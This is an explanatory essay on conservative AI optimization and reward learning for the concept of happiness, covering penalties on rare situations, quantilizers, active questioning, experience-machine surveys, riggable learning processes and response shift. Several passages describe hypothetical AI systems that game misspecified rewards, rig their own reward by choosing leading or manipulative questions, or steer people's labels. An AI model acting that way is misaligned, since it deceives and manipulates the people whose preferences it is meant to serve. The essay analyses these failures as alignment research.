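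That defence works fairly well for B and C, since many people would be glad of either life. It doesn't work for misery, for videos or, in many people's view, for A. In these examples, the cautious rules do well when every reading on the list is one that somebody could reasonably hold, and badly when the list includes an absurd one. Armstrong agrees with Filan that a system has to filter out the crazy extrapolations. A rule for combining readings can't do this, because it treats everything on the list as a possible meaning of "happy".

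## Staying close to familiar kinds of life

A system can only combine the readings it has found. Another kind of caution, which needs no list of readings, is to limit how far the system may take the world from the situations in its training data.

Armstrong's example is an AI that learns to distinguish happy humans from sad ones and ends up replacing humans with humanoid robots. Everyone in the data was human, whether happy or sad, so the labels give the AI no reason to keep anyone human. In a later post, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that a system whose goal depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extremes, and people may care about one of those. Armstrong adds that if the goal is defined only in terms of world GDP and human survival, no formula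 built from those two variables will make happiness part of it.

### A penalty for rare situations

In his 2020 post, Armstrong suggests penalizing situations that the model of the training data considers improbable. If that model gives a situation e the probability Q(e), the penalty is:

R_M(e) = log Q(e)

The logarithm of 1 is 0, and the logarithm of a smaller probability is negative. With natural logarithms, a 1 in 10 situation gets −2.3 and a 1 in a million situation gets −13.8. The formula needs some changes before anyone could use it. Any situation specified down to the position of every hair is extremely improbable, so Armstrong would group similar situations together. He would also consider setting a floor, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

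He gives two ways to combine this with the reward R from the labels. The first is a product, (max R − R) × R_M, where max R is the highest reward in the training data. The second is a sum, R + αR_M, where the engineers choose the positive number α.

The product has a serious flaw, which is that it stops penalizing improbable worlds once R reaches its maximum. Suppose max R is 10, a familiar world has Q = 0.1 and R = 8, and an unfamiliar one has Q = 0.000001 and R = 10. The familiar world scores 2 × −2.3 = −4.6. The unfamiliar one scores 0 × −13.8 = 0, the best possible score for any world with a reward of 10 or less. It would still score 0 if it were a billion times less probable, because the penalty is multiplied by zero. The problem is worse when the reward exceeds the training maximum. If the unfamiliar world had R = 12, it would score −2 × −13.8 = 27.6, and making it less probable would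 raise its score. A system that counts happy people could easily exceed the highest count in its training data.

The sum keeps the penalty at every level of reward. The familiar world wins if

8 − 2.30α > 10 − 13.82α,

which means that α has to be more than about 0.17.

| α | Familiar world | Unfamiliar world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.1 | 7.77 | 8.62 |
| 0.2 | 7.54 | 7.24 |
| 0.5 | 6.85 | 3.09 |

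A big enough reward can still outweigh the penalty. If the unfamiliar world scored 100 instead of 10, α would have to be about 8 to keep the system away from it. So the engineers need to estimate how high the rewards in unfamiliar worlds can go, which is hard when nobody has seen those worlds.

### Letting some features change

Armstrong says the full penalty is almost certainly too restrictive to be useful. If the date is one of the features, everything the system does after training is unprecedented. The penalty would also apply to any world containing people who differ from those in the training data.

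The penalty also doesn't distinguish familiar features that matter from those that don't. Armstrong describes a self-driving taxi that learns from recorded trips to the airport. In every recording the passengers survived and the taxi was yellow, so the system can't learn from the recordings that survival matters more than the taxi's color.

One remedy is to add robots labelled "not happy" to the training data, so that the reward itself distinguishes humans from robots and no separate penalty has to protect that difference. The other remedy is partial preservation, in which engineers name features that are allowed to go beyond their usual range or stop occurring together.

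Suppose the unfamiliar world differs from the familiar one only in that people live to 130. Its probability of 1 in a million might be 1 in 100,000 for the long lives multiplied by 1 in 10 for everything else. If the engineers exempt length of life from the penalty, the two worlds count as equally familiar, and the one with the higher reward wins at any α. If the 1 in 100,000 came from replacing people with robots, the engineers would keep the penalty.

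This arithmetic treats length of life as independent of the other features, but people aged 130 would also have careers, families and memories unlike anyone's in the data, and the system would still penalize those. Armstrong therefore suggests using labelled examples to identify clusters of related features. For instance, healthy people have both working digestion and normal brain activity, and engineers could allow one to occur without the other so that a medical AI concentrates on the brain. He warns that every new freedom adds ways to go wrong. Exempting "how much of the day people feel pleasure" from the penalty would remove the main obstacle to the system stimulating people's brains.

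### Avoiding situations where the reward is ambiguous

An earlier rule of Armstrong's comes closer to the actual worry because it penalizes confusion rather than rarity. *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019) discusses an imaginary species bred to enjoy slavery and Douglas Adams's fictional animal that wants to be eaten. Once such beings exist, some choices are fairly clear. There is little point in freeing slaves who love their work, and eating a willing animal is no worse than eating an unwilling one. Whether to change what these beings want is much less clear. Armstrong thinks people can avoid the problem by using robots without consciousness and growing meat in vats instead.

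He gives a situation an automatic penalty, at least initially, when it separates ideas that are normally linked in a strong preference. He adds the penalty because preferences tend to weaken in such situations. People object to slavery partly because slaves are unwilling, so they object less strongly when the slaves are willing, and a system that consulted only those weakened objections might bring about willing slavery. Other preferences can override the penalty. Ideas about sexuality that were once linked have already separated in this way, and many people, on reflection, are glad of the result.

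A commenter thought the rule would follow from ordinary good reasoning. A system that picks the best-looking option will tend to pick one it has overrated, and it can overrate strange options the most. If it underrates a good option, it only misses an opportunity, so it should guess low when unsure how good an option is. Armstrong was noncommittal at first, but agreed when asked again four years later.

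Applied to happiness, this rule treats the long-lived people and the robots differently without needing a list of exemptions. People who reach 130 in good health and enjoy their lives are happy under all the usual interpretations of happiness. A robot that smiles and reports contentment shows the usual signs of happiness without the biology that has always accompanied them, and it is unclear whether it is happy at all.

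### Choosing among ordinary actions

A *quantilizer* restricts the actions a system can take, whereas the methods so far evaluate the world that an action would produce. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. A quantilizer starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks them by expected reward, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random. It imitates people when q is 1 and becomes a maximizer as q approaches 0, though it still can't do anything that people never do.

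Suppose the ordinary actions come from staff in a care home, and one in a million of them is drugging a resident into euphoria. If the reward is felt pleasure, this action may rank highest, and a maximizer would then choose it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses any given action at most ten times as often as the staff do, so it would drug someone at most once in 100,000 choices. More generally, if actions have hidden harms, the expected harm from following the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from imitating the staff. Taylor proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee of this kind. *Explained simply*, a post about quantilizers, mentions an easy approximation, which is to sample N ordinary actions and take the best. With N = 10, this too chooses any action at most ten times as often as the staff would.

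The guarantee assumes that the reward leaves out harms but not benefits, and *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that it can fail if the reward leaves out both. For example, half the care workers might put on lively entertainment but neglect residents' medicines, which does 10 points of harm that the reward ignores. The other half might sit quietly with residents, which does 10 points of good that it also ignores. These hidden effects average 0 across the staff, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 copies only the entertainers and loses 10 points each time. If the hidden benefits could be unlimited, so could the loss, and Carey proves that only plain imitation would then have any guarantee.

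By his analysis, weighted sums of reward and imitation can do even worse. When actions are continuous, each exact action has probability 0, and a system that picks a single best one can incur unlimited hidden losses. Maximizing Armstrong's sum R + αR_M also selects a single best option, but the sum measures the familiarity of situations rather than of actions, so grouping similar situations matters a good deal.

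Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games with flawed rewards. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and a system that maximized the reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three games. One quantilizer, with q = 0.01, also did substantially better than plain imitation in the hopping game, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including the pinball game, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied.

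MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A system that makes many decisions about one person's life has a similar problem if it samples each decision separately. With q = 0.1, it may follow a particular sequence of ten decisions up to ten billion times as often as a human would. Choosing a plan for the whole life at once avoids this, but requires examples of whole lives.

Armstrong's main objection in *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?* is that there is no principled way to set q. Suppose that in one care home the best 1% of ordinary actions are mostly good but the top 0.1% are harmful. In another, where the staff are negligent, only the top 0.05% do any good. Setting q at 1% works tolerably in the first home but mostly copies negligence in the second, while 0.05% works in the second but does only harm in the first. The system can't use the rewards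 to tell which home it is in, because the rewards may be wrong.

The same complaint applies to pessimistic agents. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe a learner that applies the worst-case rule to a set of models of the world. A single number controls how pessimistic the learner is by changing the size of the set. Armstrong asks what a cautious AI should do if it finds a red button connected to nuclear weapons. The right choice depends on whether the button launches the missiles or cancels a launch, and a general level of caution doesn't tell the AI which it does.

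### What would stay the same

All these methods favour the present in some way, which could mean missing very large gains in human welfare. There has never been a world without Alzheimer's disease, a world where most people live to 130, or one with forms of happiness as new to us as music once was. Under the penalty log Q, all three count as unfamiliar, just as the robots do. Cohen's thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, proves that a sufficiently pessimistic learner would probably avoid causing any given novel event that its human mentor would never cause. This is reassuring about disasters, but it could also apply to curing Alzheimer's, which no doctor has ever done.

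When suffering is typical, the penalty discourages the system from relieving it. Suppose nine in ten of the elderly people in the training data live with chronic pain, α is 0.5, and relieving someone's pain adds 1 point to the reward. A life in pain is nine times as probable as one without, so relieving pain increases the penalty by 0.5 × log 9, or about 1.1 points, and the system leaves the pain alone. It would even make a net gain of about 0.1 points by causing pain in someone who had none, because the penalty is based on how each life compares with the typical life rather than with that person's own past. Exempting pain from the penalty would fix this case, but engineers would have to find every such case in advance.

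In the discussion of the 2019 post, a commenter reversed the question and asked whether people who already lived in a happier world, where nobody could conceive of liberty or prestige, would be right to change to ours. The commenter found this ambiguous and accepted some bias towards the status quo, but worried about locking it in. Armstrong replied that the rule locks in people's present values, not their present circumstances. A system that has learned those values can make large changes that serve them, including ones that trade some goods for others.

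This reply works for his rule about ambiguous situations but not for log Q, because log Q measures how people live rather than what they value. However common chronic pain is, almost everyone who has it wants it to stop.

A very capable system could not stay entirely within familiar situations. *Beyond the human training distribution* imagines an AI running a company that makes partly sentient teddy bears from cloned human brain tissue. Even an AI that avoided such plans might hire someone who then used their salary to make the bears. It could refuse to hire that person, but refusing has downsides, and it would have to decide whether to accept them. Doing nothing isn't always safe either. The discussion of *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* acknowledges that freezing whenever every option looks bad is a poor strategy for people and would eventually be one for machines.

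### Being cautious only where the readings disagree

Armstrong proposes making a system more cautious the more its reward splinters. Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has a similar agenda, in which a system should detect that it is in an unfamiliar or uncertain situation, then ask for help or fall back on a safe action. He notes that researchers have studied the detection step widely for image classifiers but less for systems that act.

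The two kinds of caution treat these changes differently:

| Change | In the training data? | Do the readings agree? | Penalty for rarity | Caution about conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curing Alzheimer's disease | No | Yes | Discourages it | Allows it |
| Years of artificial euphoria | No | No | Discourages it | Discourages it |
| Leaving common pain untreated | Yes | Yes, it is bad | Encourages it | Gives it no protection |
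| A promotion that separates a parent from their children | Yes | No | Allows it | Discourages it |

Caution about conflict handles the cure and pain cases better than staying close to familiar lives does. It is stricter in the promotion case, which seems reasonable when a machine might otherwise decide for someone. It also fits Armstrong's argument in his 2021 post that anyone relying on a cautious rule should have a reason to expect it to work, and can then penalize the source of the risk directly. If unfamiliar lives are risky because the meaning of "happy" is unclear there, the penalty should apply to that lack of clarity.

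However, a system that is cautious only when its readings conflict will fail to flag the robots if none of those readings involves biology. The penalty for rarity would still detect the change, provided the model represented it. That is a good reason to keep measuring unfamiliarity, but as a signal to look for missing readings rather than as a reason to refuse. If the system noticed a world without biological people, it could go back to the original clips, find that everyone in them was biological, and add "happy and biological" to its list. A cure for Alzheimer's would prompt the same search, and the system could go ahead if it found no reading on which the patients were worse off.

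## Asking people what they mean by happiness

When a system's interpretations of "happy" conflict, it can ask people which one they meant. People won't answer thousands of questions, so the system has to choose its questions carefully. Armstrong wants it to look for interpretations that fit the labelled examples but are hard to satisfy together, then ask the questions whose answers would best distinguish them.

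### Which question to ask

In this example, a system can again give someone one of four invented lives: brain stimulation with persuasion (A), demanding projects (B), balance (C) or the person's ordinary life (D). The system gives equal weight to three readings of happiness (felt pleasure, life evaluation and a list of goods) and asks the person which of two lives is happier. The table shows the answer each reading predicts. The last column shows the average value of Armstrong's measure of conflict after the person answers, compared with 2.33 at the start.

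| Question | Felt pleasure | Life evaluation | List of goods | Information gained | Conflict left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C or D? | C | C | C | 0 bits | 2.33 |
| B or C? | C | B | B | 0.92 bits | 0.67 |
| A or B? | A | A | B | 0.92 bits | 0 |

The first question is useless because every reading predicts the same answer. The other two are equally informative, since each separates one reading from the rest, but "A or B?" is better because either answer settles which life to recommend. If the person says A, both remaining readings rank A first, and if they say B, only the list of goods remains. Answering B to "B or C?" would leave life evaluation and the list of goods, which recommend different lives.

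This calculation assumes that the person means exactly one of the three readings. Someone who cares equally about all three would also call A happier, because it has the highest average score. The system would then discard the list of goods and give this person a life that scores 2 out of 10 on something they care about. To avoid this, the system would have to consider mixtures of the three readings and ask more questions.

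*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) extends Inverse Reward Design so that a system can choose which questions to ask. In the paper's example, Alice is setting up an assistant to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. At first she tells it only to minimize the price, and it picks a $6 flight. After she adds a penalty for stops, it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants, and she thinks she has finished. But she never mentioned overnight flights, so the assistant later buys one because it is cheap.

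The active method would offer Alice two reward functions that both ignore stops. One picks the $6 flight and the other picks an $8 daytime flight. She likes the $7 flight better than either, but when she chooses the $8 flight, the assistant learns that she dislikes flying overnight. It would not have learned this by asking only which flight was best. A happiness system could likewise learn a lot by asking someone to compare two lives they would never choose, such as a lonely success and a sociable failure.

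The method picks the question with the highest expected information:

information = H(answer | question) − average over possible rewards of H(answer | question, true reward)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the system's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain given what the person wanted. Suppose two equally likely readings predict opposite answers, each with 95% confidence. The first term is 1 bit, the second is about 0.29 bits, and the question provides about 0.71 bits of information. If the clip shows a blurred face and both readings predict an even split, both terms are 1 bit and the question provides no information. A system that chooses questions by this formula therefore avoids those that are merely confusing.

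In tests with 20 questions each, Mindermann and colleagues often recovered the true reward completely. Even randomly chosen small questions did better than ordinary Inverse Reward Design after about five answers. Questions about simple rewards, which add up separate features, also revealed rewards in which features interact. That would be useful for happiness, because pleasure might count for more in a life that is going well.

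However, all the answers came from a computer model of a person, which made mistakes at exactly the rate the method assumed. The method also can't learn the value of a feature that never appears in the training environment. Asking Alice about ordinary flights wouldn't show what she thinks of space travel, just as asking people to compare ordinary lives wouldn't show what they think of permanent artificial euphoria.

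### Learning a label or learning a reading

A system can use an answer to learn about one case or about a whole interpretation of happiness. The commenter who thought that features apply by degrees also suggested that if people approved a specific plan, it would perfectly match something desirable, and this would outweigh everything else about it. Their approval would settle what to do about that plan, but it would give the system little help with the next one.

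If the system instead treats the answer as evidence about which reading people meant, it can apply the answer to thousands of other cases, as the CoinRun agent did with its single bit of feedback. But a careless answer then affects all of those cases too. Answering "A" to "A or B?" without thinking sends the system towards brain stimulation, whereas carelessly marking one clip "happy" adds only one bad label. A sensible check would be to show people some surprising consequences of the reading they seem to have chosen and ask whether they still agree.

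A commenter on Armstrong's 2022 explanation of concept extrapolation doubted that people could be shown the choice. An engineer can print two pictures and ask which one matches the label, but an advanced AI's conflict might be between two extremely complicated abstract concepts that don't look like anything. The commenter considered making the AI want to find out what people want, so that it would use its own intelligence to phrase the question. Asking people would then no longer be an independent check on that part of the AI's motivation.

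Language models make the first half of this objection less serious, because they can describe an abstract difference in words. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a model interview people about subjects such as when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The interviews often revealed more about people's views than instructions people wrote themselves. People also said the interviews raised considerations they had not thought of, which is helpful but means some of them may have formed their opinions during the interview.

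Most language models rarely ask such questions without special training. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) suspect this is because the people who rate replies during training usually see one reply at a time, and a direct answer looks better than a question. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained a model to question simulated users before helping them with everyday tasks. After two rounds of training, its replies were preferable to the original model's on 72% of tasks. But each simulated user had a description of their tastes, written before the conversation, that no question could change. Real people have no such description of their views on unfamiliar kinds of happiness.

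### Unexpressed and unsettled preferences

Armstrong distinguishes real preferences that people haven't described in enough detail from preferences that are fundamentally undefined. Asking more questions helps clarify the first kind, but feedback alone can't settle the second.

Someone who hates loud parties will say so however the system phrases the question, even if they have never told it before. The same person may have no opinion about whether people with anterograde amnesia can be happy. They might say yes if the question describes a patient laughing with her daughter, and no if it mentions that she will have forgotten the visit by evening. The system gets a clear answer in both cases, so a single answer doesn't show whether the person already had the preference.

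A practical way to test whether people's answers reflect a preference is to ask about the same lives again in different words, on another day, or on behalf of somebody else. Answers that stay the same probably reflect a preference that can be learned. If they change with the wording, collecting more of them will mostly measure the effect of the wording. The test isn't perfect, because people can consistently repeat a shared mistake or change their answer because they misread a question, but it is much better than assuming that every answer reveals a preference.

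### Reversing the experience machine

Philosophers have done a similar test with lives that nobody has lived. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and many philosophers took this as strong evidence that pleasure isn't the only thing that makes a life go well. If a system is going to ask people questions like this, it matters whether their answers stay the same when the question changes.

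In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published a survey that reversed the choice. He asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. In one version they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and in another they were really millionaires in Monaco.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested Nozick's original question and a new one about a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, where his experiences were far more enjoyable. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

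| Choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|
| Plug in, from ordinary life (Weijers) | 16% |
| Stay in, or leave for prison (De Brigard) | 87% |
| Stay in, or leave for Monaco (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Best life for Boris, machine more enjoyable (Weijers) | 55% |
| Best life for Boris, equally enjoyable (Cosker-Rowland) | 10% |

Some of the differences between these figures are reasonable. As Cosker-Rowland points out, people can value both pleasure and contact with reality but care more about pleasure. Such people would stay in the machine to avoid prison, feel less sure about Monaco, and choose reality for Boris when he would lose nothing by it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that only 13% of De Brigard's participants chose reality, but that figure comes from the prison version and doesn't measure people's general opinion of reality.

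The Monaco result is harder to explain this way. Real life as a millionaire should be more attractive than ordinary real life, yet half the students turned it down, while only 16% of the people given Nozick's question turned down real life. De Brigard attributed such answers to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds that people may also be avoiding risk. The bias itself seems real. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four classic experiments on ordinary decisions, such as how to allocate a budget, and found strong support for the bias in three.

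De Brigard had only 24 students for each version, so his 50% could easily be 30% or 70% in a larger group. The philosopher Basil Smith later asked a similar question of a more varied group from two countries, and 71% preferred to stay in the machine, compared with 59% in De Brigard's closest version. Smith's question emphasized having to start a new life more, which might explain most of the difference.

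The effect of the status quo also looks smaller when fewer other things differ between the scenarios. In an earlier pair of surveys, Weijers asked whether a stranger should connect to a machine permanently. When the stranger had already spent half his life in one, 75 of 124 students (about 60%) said yes. When he had not, 45 of 93 (about 48%) said yes. A difference of 12 points could reverse a majority vote, but it is much smaller than the gap between 16% and 87%, and with samples this small it might be due to chance.

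Even a real preference for the status quo need not be a bias. According to *Experience machine experiments*, Smith argued that people may stay where they are to keep their existing relationships, which could be rational. Someone who leaves a machine they have lived in all their life loses everyone they have ever known. A system that might correct for inertia would have to distinguish it from loyalty, which it should respect.

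It could learn some of this by asking people why. In Weijers's survey, about a third of the people who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that ignored the terms of the question, such as the worry that the machine might break down. Some said they had responsibilities to others, which is a good reason to refuse but doesn't show which life they thought was better for them. In Cosker-Rowland's survey of 81 people, eight chose the machine, and seven of them had either ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

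That survey didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as badly flawed for that reason. The missing option probably didn't change the result much, because only one of the 73 people who chose reality wrote in their explanation that the choice made no difference, and most wrote that reality mattered in itself.

Asking experts instead of ordinary people wouldn't solve the problem. Some people without philosophical training reject the experience machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2018) studied whether philosophers answer more consistently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers were only slightly more consistent across different versions of the thought experiment, and 46% of those who chose reality had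 imagined the scenario incorrectly in some way, compared with 39% of other people.

The surveys suggest that people have a fairly settled preference for reality when nothing else is at stake, but no settled view of how much pleasure would outweigh it. A system could learn that preference by asking. If it asked exactly how much pleasure would outweigh reality, people would give an answer, but they might give a different one if the story changed slightly.

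### Predicting what would make us happy

Even stable answers about happiness can leave out other things people care about. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked people to compare pairs of options, such as a well-paid job that left them short of sleep and a less well-paid one that didn't. People usually said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier, but not always. Their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and family's happiness helped explain the exceptions.

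People can give different answers to "Which would you choose?" and "Which would make you happier?" Someone who picks a better-paid job over one that would make them happier may have made no mistake, if they are willing to give up some happiness to support their family. A system that treated their choice as a label for "happy" would learn the wrong concept, and a system that asked only about happiness would miss that they cared more about supporting their family.

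People also mispredict how they will feel. In a 1998 study, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after a decision about tenure, a permanent university post. The professors expected the decision to make a big difference. But former assistant professors who had been through it in the previous few years were about equally happy whether or not they had got tenure.

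Some of these errors may come from how the questions are worded. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that people predict how they will feel about an event, but later report how they feel in general. A professor could be bitter about being denied tenure and still be fairly cheerful most of the time. If both questions asked about the same feeling, people's predictions might prove more accurate than the tenure study suggests. A system can make the same mistake if it asks "How would you feel about living to 130?" and uses the answer to predict how someone would feel on an ordinary day at that age.

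In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes a deeper difficulty. Some experiences change what we care about, and we can't know what they are like until we have them. Her examples include having a child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire. Afterwards we know what the new life is like, but we judge it with our new preferences. If every vampire recommends being a vampire, that may be because it is wonderful or because becoming one changes people's tastes.

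A system can at least ask many parents about having a child and look at how their answers vary, but it has nobody to ask about a kind of life that has never existed. Paul suggests that people can decide whether to choose a new kind of life partly by whether they want to discover what it is like and who they would become. A system could learn from such an answer that someone is willing to try the life, but could not use it as a label for how happy the life is.

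### Choosing a question for its answer

When people's answers depend on the question, a system can choose its goal by choosing what to ask. Suppose it could ask "Would you like to feel wonderful every day?" or "Would you like an electrode to keep you content whatever happened to your family?" Both questions describe a life of brain stimulation, but many people would say yes to the first and no to the second. If the system can foresee this, and finds felt pleasure easier to produce than the list of goods, it can ask the first question and get people to approve the goal it would score best on.

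Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, gave this problem a mathematical form. They consider a system that learns its reward function while it is already trying to maximize it. A *learning process* is a rule that gives each possible reward function a probability after each possible history of actions and observations. If h is a history, the average reward function that the system has learned by the end of it is:

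e(h) = Σ P(R | h) R, summed over the reward functions R

The process is *riggable* if the system can change the expected value of e(h) by acting differently. It is *unriggable* if that expected value is the same whatever the system does from any point on. A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine the reward and the system's observations only help it work out what those facts are:

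P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over the possible worlds μ

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse doesn't always hold. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which career the first parent they ask recommends. Being a banker earns a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, and being a doctor earns a reward of 1 under the doctor reward function.

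| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the first row, the child finds out what both parents think. In the middle row, the child can't make "banker" more likely, but if the parents happen to disagree, the career depends on which parent the child asks. In the last row, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask.

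A riggable system may even accept a loss under every reward function to get the answer that brings more reward. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because a banker's reward is 9 after losing that point and a doctor's reward is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid where a simulated agent could visit either parent, collect money or collect a stethoscope. They treated the mother's answer as correct and deducted 0.1 points for each step. When the agent knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", it still went to ask the mother before collecting the money. It earned 9.5 points, but would have earned 9.9 by going straight to the money.

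When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking them. Until it asked, it gave the banker reward half the weight, so it went for the money, with an expected score of 4.9. Under the correct reward, it scored −0.1, while collecting the stethoscope would have scored 0.9. The equivalent for happiness would be a system that suspects people don't want constant euphoria but produces it without asking, because it still gives some weight to felt pleasure.

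Making the process unriggable did not prevent every mistake or trick. When each parent's answer was independently random, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 points but averaged 2.45, because the parents disagreed half the time. An agent that always asked the mother got 5.0.

Their remedy is to base the reward on an answer the system can't affect. If the system is told to maximize the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour, it can rig the outcome by writing the reward itself. It can't rig the outcome if it is told to maximize the reward that somebody would have written had the system never been switched on. It can still tamper with the envelope, but it learns nothing about its goal by doing so.

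A happiness system built this way would aim at what people would have said about happiness if the system had never spoken to them. That removes its incentive to ask leading questions. But somebody must still choose the question and define "ask" and "people" precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so protecting the process conflicts with letting people correct it.

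The remedy is also weakest when people's preferences are unsettled. If people have never thought about spending years in artificial euphoria, the answer they would have given depends on who would have asked them and how. An uninfluenceable process guarantees only that the system didn't choose the answer, so the answer may still be a poor one.

### When advice fails

Armstrong's other remedy is to teach the system which questions are manipulative. People would label example questions and answers as manipulative or not, and the system would prefer questions that resemble the honest ones. It could also propose new questions and ask people whether they consider them manipulative. Those requests would have to be honest too, as Armstrong notes, so the system needs some understanding of manipulation before it can learn more.

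This would probably catch crude cases, such as the question about feeling wonderful every day that doesn't mention the electrode. But "manipulative", like "happy", is a label learned from examples, so it can splinter too. In ordinary life, manipulative questions usually contain a falsehood, hide something important or put pressure on the listener. A capable system might ask an accurate, complete and polite question on the one evening when the person is lonely enough to say yes, and raters who saw only the text would call it fair.

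Armstrong expects the method to stop working eventually. As the system becomes more powerful, it will be able to get any answer using only questions that count as honest. It will also be able to predict and steer the labels that people give to questions about manipulation. He argues that people then have nothing left to teach it, because it already knows any lesson they could give or knows that it could have got the opposite one.

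If the system can predict that people will say chronic pain makes them less happy, and no honest question would get them to say otherwise, their answer adds no information. But the system hasn't manipulated the answer and can still use it as a guide. If one honest question would lead people to accept artificial euphoria and another would lead them to refuse it, their consent no longer shows what they want. People's advice therefore fails first on subjects where their preferences are unsettled, possibly long before it fails on others.

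A system could report the conflict instead of picking one version of the question. It could show people both versions, tell them how others had answered each one, and let them argue about the difference. This might help some people settle their views, and would at least stop the system from presenting one answer as final. But the system would still choose the order, the examples and when to stop, and a sufficiently capable system could predict how each choice would affect the result.

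Beyond that point, Armstrong expects the system to use its own judgement to extend the reward and its understanding of manipulation. He calls this completing the process of idealization. Much of that judgement would come from what the system had already learned, so the questions people answered while they could still teach it would matter a great deal.

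## When pursuing happiness changes what people mean by it

A system that spends years trying to make people happy changes how they live, and that can change what they count as happiness, even if the system never asks a leading question. When engineers later ask these people to label new clips, the people may label as "happy" the kind of life the system has given them. The system then treats those labels as evidence that it did well and does more of the same.

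Armstrong's police AI gets into a similar loop. In its training data, the laws are fixed or change for reasons unconnected with the AI, and it earns its reward by enforcing them. Armstrong splits this goal into two features, the content of the law and its enforcement. During training, the AI controls only enforcement. Once it is powerful enough to influence legislation, it controls both, and repealing an awkward law may be easier than enforcing it. Armstrong counts this change as another form of model splintering and suggests that the AI should be especially cautious about it.

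Whether a woman calls her life happy likewise depends on how it is going and on the standard she uses to judge it. The system had not influenced the raters' standards when they labelled the original clips. Later, the system can get a better label from her by improving her life or by changing her standard. She may not notice that her standard has changed, whereas anyone can look up whether a law has.

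### Three changes behind one score

Suppose the woman rates her happiness at 5 out of 10 before the system arrives and at 8 a year later. She may feel better. She may feel the same as before but use the numbers differently, perhaps because she has met people who are much worse off. Or she may have changed what she means by "happy", for example from being close to her friends to being free of worry.

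Health researchers call this problem *response shift*, and they have studied it because patients' ratings often stay high while their health gets worse. In 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz used the term for changes in how people use a scale, what they value most and what they take the question to be about. It is useful for a system that pursues happiness to separate changes of scale from changes of meaning, because a change of scale can be corrected, at least in principle, while a change of meaning gives the system a different goal.

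Engineers could look for the difference by showing the woman some of the original clips again and asking her to compare lives that have some features of happiness but not others.

| What changed | Her feelings from day to day | Her ratings of the old clips | Which of two lives she calls happier |
|---|---|---|---|
| She feels better | Better | The same | The same |
| She uses the scale differently | The same | Nearly all higher | The same |
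| She means something else | May be the same | Some higher, some lower | Different |

These patterns are idealized. All three changes can happen together, and a cheerful person may rate everyone's life more generously without changing her scale.

Studies of illness and disability show how hard the changes are to separate. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with serious, lasting disabilities, and 54% described their quality of life as good or excellent. To find out whether such answers reflect how people feel from moment to moment, Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) used handheld computers to ask dialysis patients and healthy people about their moods repeatedly over a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people expected dialysis to make them much more miserable.

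Asking people repeatedly how they feel reduces errors of memory, but their answers still depend on the scale they use. A patient who reports a pleasant mood may be comparing it with last month in hospital. Researchers sometimes check for this with a *then-test*, in which they ask patients after treatment to rate again how they felt before it. If a patient rated her health at 5 before treatment and now rates that same period at 3, researchers attribute the difference to a change in her scale. But she could also have forgotten how she felt.

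The patients may be right about their happiness, since many have probably adapted well. But a system rewarded only for their mood ratings would gain little from preventing kidney disease, even if nearly every patient would rather be healthy.

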